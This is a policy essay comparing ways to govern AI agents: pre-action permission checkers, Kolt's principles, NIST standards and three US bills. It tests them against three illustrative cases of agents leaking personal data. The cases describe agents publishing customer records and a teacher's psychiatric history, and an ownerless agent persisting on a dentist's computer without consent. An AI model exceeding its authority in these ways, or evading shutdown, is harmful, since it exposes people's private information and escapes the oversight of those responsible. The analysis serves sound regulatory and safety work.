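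Something outside the model has to enforce the limits, because a model can misread or ignore an instruction. A prototype built by Joshi and colleagues shows how this could work by checking each action before an agent takes it. It refuses anything that no rule permits, so the consultant would not have had to think of public code-sharing sites in advance. One rule can also cover a whole class of information, so a ban on reading health records automatically applies to children's cancer records if somebody has classified them as health records.

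The program can also attach duties to a permission. In one example, an agent may install software but must then notify the company's head of security, and the program raises an alarm if the notice is late. In early measurements, each check took less than a hundredth of a second, so checking 300 actions would add at most three seconds.

Limits on authority tend to loosen over time. Joshi and colleagues report that financial firms have gradually relaxed their agents' approval requirements, until a system had high-risk powers under oversight meant for a cautious trial, without anyone having decided to allow this. An authorisation should therefore expire, so that the named person has to decide whether to renew it.

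The legal scholar Noam Kolt, who co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, takes a broader approach in his article *Governing AI Agents*. He starts from the problems people have with human agents, such as employees and brokers, who know more about the work than the people they work for, have to use discretion, and may not be loyal. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt argues that these remedies may not work well on AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and can make decisions people find strange.

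He proposes three principles for new rules and technology: inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means that an agent should serve wider interests than those of the person instructing it. Visibility means that people can find out where agents operate and what they do, for example through agent identifiers. Liability means that the law makes people or companies pay for the harm agents cause. Inclusivity adds to the authorized agency scheme because it would cover the interests of the 140 payroll employees, who gave the agent no instructions and had the most to lose. But these principles are for people who write rules, and a host would still need a rule for when to suspend an agent.

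NIST, the US standards institute, may supply some of the technical detail. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative covers industry standards, shared protocols that let different companies' agents work together, and research on the security and identity of agents. It relies on voluntary standards, which often leave the hardest part to the companies that adopt them. Joshi and colleagues cite AIUC-1, a certification standard that requires companies to prevent unauthorised actions by agents but does not specify how their software should do it. In April 2026 the main US banking regulators also left agents out of their new guidance on model risk, while holding each bank responsible for governing them.

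### Three bills in Congress

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
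| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (revised version) | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | Yes, but without binding federal safety standards | The government must approve a model before its release | The Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders |
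| Liability | Hashim and colleagues describe no new rule | Hashim and colleagues describe no new rule | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| Agents run by small operators | Not the target | Not the target | Not the target, though their victims might be able to sue the developer |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version in July. According to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, large developers would have had to publish a plan for managing risk and undergo a yearly independent audit. Very large ones would also have faced continuing assessments by licensed verification organisations.

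According to a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the July version would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding. PolicyRisk puts the limit at about 45 days for provisional orders and generally 90 for final ones, which the Secretary could renew. This is an improvement on the AI Kill Switch Act, which has no time limit, but 45 days is still far too long for an agent that has leaked one file.

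According to FAI, a think tank that favours the bill, the July version would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure by developers. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, though Obernolte had not formally joined it.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would go further by requiring approval for every advanced model before release, so the government wouldn't need to find an emergency first. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official.

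The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it has the broadest powers of the three and is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its emergency power is for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That power would take effect almost at once, while most of the other measures would start 18 months later, in September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027.

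Small operators would have few if any duties under these bills. The draft that became FRONTIER did not directly cover most deployers, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The payroll consultant develops no models and earns far less.

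The emergency powers also depend on a kind of harm that leaks rarely cause. According to FPF, the earlier draft defined catastrophic risk in terms of death, serious injury and property damage. California's law on frontier models uses a similar definition, with thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. A leak of a million medical records might meet neither threshold. If FRONTIER keeps the earlier definition, its emergency powers won't apply to most leaks.

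All three bills regulate models, but the payroll leak came from the accounts and permissions around the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules for particular models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when people use agents. They describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small office shop. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. The *Journal*'s staff were presumably trying harder to trick it, as strangers on the internet would. Testing a model before release can therefore show that it has dangerous abilities, but it is a poor way to predict what an agent will do with somebody's files.

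### The three cases hour by hour

In the first case, a travel company's coding agent repairs a booking page. To show reviewers the result, it posts screenshots and a sample file on a public page, which exposes the names, phone numbers and bookings of 8,000 customers. The company is American, and many of the customers live in Europe.

In the second case, an agent finds a teacher's psychiatric records among files stolen from an American clinic and publishes a blog article about her illness. The agent uses a commercial model and a rented server, and nobody knows who operates it or whether they asked for the article.

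The third case involves an agent that has outlived its operator. It runs an open-weight model on a dental practice's computer without the dentist's knowledge. The agent publishes authentic records from an American city showing that officials hid failed fire-safety tests in three apartment blocks. The records also contain the phone numbers of 12 tenants who had complained.

The times below are illustrative, and count hours from publication under today's rules.

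| Step | Customer records | Medical history | Official documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection | 60: a security researcher emails the company | 9: a friend sends the teacher a link | 5: a reporter finds the records |
| Stop | 61: the company suspends the agent | 1,000: the host suspends the server | 520: the dentist disconnects the computer |
| Removal | 63: an employee deletes the page | 33: the blog platform deletes the article | 30: the platform hides the phone numbers and leaves the rest |
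| Tracing | 65: the logs identify the agent and the employee who started it | 1,400: the trail ends at a false name and a prepaid card | 500: investigators find the computer but no operator |
| Claim | 132: notice to the European regulator is due; customers' claims follow after about 4,400 | None, because there is nobody to sue | None against an operator; the tenants might sue the city |

In the second and third cases, the platform acts long before anyone can stop the agent.

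### A coding agent exposes customer records

Most of the travel company's delay came before anyone noticed the leak. After the researcher's email arrived, the company took only three hours to stop the agent and delete the page.

Limits on the agent's authority could have prevented the leak. The checking program would have blocked the agent from creating a public page unless a rule allowed it. It could have done this based on the destination alone, without recognising a customer's name in a screenshot. But as with the leaks Glow found, the check would have had to run on the employee's computer and cover personal accounts.

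If the company had given the agent broad permission to use the code-sharing site, the leak would still have happened, but the program could have notified the security team of every new public page. If the notice had arrived six minutes after publication, staff might have deleted the page within the hour. The company's 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator would also have started at that point and expired at about hour 72 instead of hour 132.

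Naming a responsible human would change little, because the company can already identify the employee from its own logs. The authorized agency scheme works best in this case because the company wants to control its agent and can pay for the software to do so.

A NIST standard would have no effect until the company or its suppliers adopted it. It could then spare the company from designing its own checks, and business customers could require compliance in their contracts. Kolt's principle of inclusivity might help at the publication step if developers trained agents to consider the people named in a file as well as the reviewers who want to see it.

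None of the three bills would make the company detect, stop or remove the leak sooner. MONITOR's approval process might reveal that a model tends to create public pages, but a regulator looking for catastrophic risks would have little reason to refuse approval over it. The SAFE AI Act could change the customers' claim. They might argue that the model's developer should pay because nobody intended the posting. The developer would reply that posting a screenshot isn't an action "against" anybody, and that the travel company chose the permissions.

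The customers could already sue the travel company, which can pay, so winning that argument would mostly change how the travel company and the developer split the cost. The new claim could still be worthwhile, because the developer can correct a faulty behavior in every copy of the model, while the travel company can only protect its own customers.

### An anonymous operator's agent publishes a medical history

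The blog platform deletes the article at hour 33, a day after the teacher complains. The agent keeps running for another 40 days and can post the article elsewhere. The teacher has to get a court order for the blog's records, which lead her lawyer to the server's host. The host suspends the server, but the host's customer gave a false name.

In this case only the owner has the right to interrupt the agent, and the owner doesn't want to use it. The right protects an owner whose agent won't stop, or whose supplier won't switch it off, but it doesn't help the teacher. To protect outsiders, a scheme would also need to let them report an agent to someone who can suspend it, as Perez's reform would do through orders to hosts.

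The rest of the authorized agency scheme would help only if companies refused to serve agents that had no valid authorisation. Suppose the host, the model provider and the blog platform all refused, and an issuer had checked the operator's name. If the teacher got a court order against the issuer in five days, she would have the operator's name at about hour 130, whereas under today's rules she still doesn't have it at hour 1,400. If the issuer could also suspend the authorisation on plausible evidence, the agent might lose all three services by hour 12.

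The operator could still pay somebody else to register, or log in to the blog as an ordinary person. A common NIST standard would make it easier for the three companies to refuse customers, because they would have one kind of authorisation to check, but it wouldn't require them to refuse anyone.

Of these ideas, only Kolt's first principle might protect the teacher from an operator who set out to hurt her. A model trained to consider outsiders' interests might refuse to write the article. The operator could try a different model, as MJ Rathbun's operator did for other reasons, so the principle would work well only if most developers trained their models this way.

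FRONTIER and MONITOR would not help her, because many models could write such an article and the danger comes mainly from the operator's set-up.

The SAFE AI Act might for the first time give the teacher someone to sue, but its value to her depends on whose intentions count. If the agent wrote about her on its own, she could call the article an unintended action by the model. If the operator ordered it, the developer could call it deliberate misuse by a customer. She can't tell which happened because only the operator knows, and the operator is hiding. Congress could solve this by presuming that the action was unintended unless the developer produced evidence of an order. The developer would often also be the model provider, and its logs might contain that evidence.

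She would also have to prove which developer's model wrote the article, which a snapshot of the server might show.

### An ownerless agent publishes evidence of wrongdoing

In this timeline, the platform sensibly hides the tenants' phone numbers and leaves the fire safety evidence where the tenants can read it. The agent keeps running because investigators need almost three weeks to find the computer.

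None of the proposals would speed up that search much. The authorized agency scheme assumes that an agent has an owner and a chain of authorisation, and this one has neither. The dentist owns the computer and has the right to interrupt the agent, but doesn't know the agent exists until about hour 500. An identifier might show who registered the agent years ago, but nobody would be there to take responsibility for it.

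The scheme could, however, make the publication step worse. If platforms refused every upload from an unauthorised agent, the records might never have appeared, and the tenants would still believe that their homes had passed the tests. A platform that turns such agents away should have a way to handle material that looks important, such as passing it to a staff member who can contact a regulator or a newsroom. This would also keep the tenants' phone numbers private.

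An emergency order under FRONTIER or the SAFE AI Act would not stop this agent, because the order would go to the developer of a model that people have already downloaded. Under MONITOR, the government could block the release of a future open-weight model by refusing to approve it, but copies of existing models would remain, and a developer abroad might publish the new model's files anyway.

Emergency powers could matter more if the agent used a commercial model and the documents came from a federal department, because the government would have a motive to suspend the model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which embarrassing documents don't pose. But a preliminary finding would be enough for a provisional order, which could last about 45 days.

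Liability is also a problem in this case. Under the SAFE AI Act, the 12 tenants might sue the model's developer because the agent exposed their phone numbers, which seems fair if the developer could have prevented it. The officials might sue too, since they are also third parties and the developer never intended the agent to expose them. A developer worried about such claims could train its models not to disclose wrongdoing. The Act's final text should exclude claims over true information on public matters but still let private individuals like the tenants sue.

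### Which proposal would change which step

| Proposal | Customer records | Medical history | Official documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized agency | Could prevent publication; otherwise faster detection, stop and removal | Faster tracing and perhaps a faster stop, if companies turn away unauthorised agents | No faster stop; could block publication of the evidence |
| Kolt's principles | Might prevent publication | Might prevent publication; tracing if the agent has an identifier | Might lead the agent to leave out the phone numbers |
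| NIST standards | Nothing until companies adopt them; then easier prevention | Nothing until companies adopt them; then easier tracing | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| MONITOR Act | Probably nothing | Nothing | Nothing for models people have already downloaded |
| SAFE AI Act | Claim: another company to sue | Claim: perhaps the only company to sue | Claim: perhaps the developer, if anyone can identify the model |

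FRONTIER's sponsors designed the bill for much larger disasters, so its empty row isn't a reason to reject it, but the bill shouldn't be presented as an answer to leaks. Neither should most of the SAFE AI Act, apart from its liability rule.

Because the bills would not override stronger state laws, a state could add rules for operators without waiting for Congress. PolicyRisk notes that even the July version of FRONTIER, which overrode more state law, let states regulate how deployers and users use AI. A state might start with agents that can both read sensitive information and publish on the open web, leaving out those that, for example, only sort their owner's photographs. It could require each covered agent to have a verified name, an expiry date and a working way to report it, and could also make insurance compulsory.

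### The costs

People would lose some anonymity under the authorized agency scheme, and a chain of authorization can reveal much more than one name. If an employee secretly lets a reporter's agent read company files, the chain would lead from the published story to the employee. A court deciding whether to open a sealed chain should therefore treat its links as it would a reporter's notes.

Some of the federal rules would be expensive for small developers, because many of the costs are about the same for a company of any size. Suppose approval for one model costs $2 million. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it, and one with $10 million would spend 20%. Tiers like those in FRONTIER's July version reduce this problem. A liability rule is harder to adjust, since a victim's loss doesn't depend on the developer's size. Some small developers might stop releasing open-weight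 models, leaving fewer for researchers and for people like Hugging Face's investigators, who needed one to analyse the break-in.

An operator's duties should depend on what information the agent can read and where it can send it, rather than on the operator's revenue. The payroll consultant's business is tiny, but he has the home addresses of 140 people. He also can't be expected to write dozens of rules for a checking program, so the makers of agent programs would have to supply sensible ones, starting with a ban on publishing.

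All three bills would give more power to the Commerce Department, which issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic. A law that requires written findings and time limits would be better than another unexplained letter. But requiring approval before release, as MONITOR would, lets an official delay an application for months without ordering anyone to stop, and the public may never know what was held back. The law should therefore set a deadline for each decision and require the government to publish its reasons, leaving out only what would help an attacker.

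Private organisations would gain power as well. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verifiers, who might be too lenient with the companies they assess. FRONTIER's July version would have required the head of Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry. Organisations that issue authorisations would need similar supervision. If two or three companies decided who could run an agent, they could shut out a critic or a competitor by refusing to register them, so anyone they turned down should get reasons and a quick appeal to somebody else.
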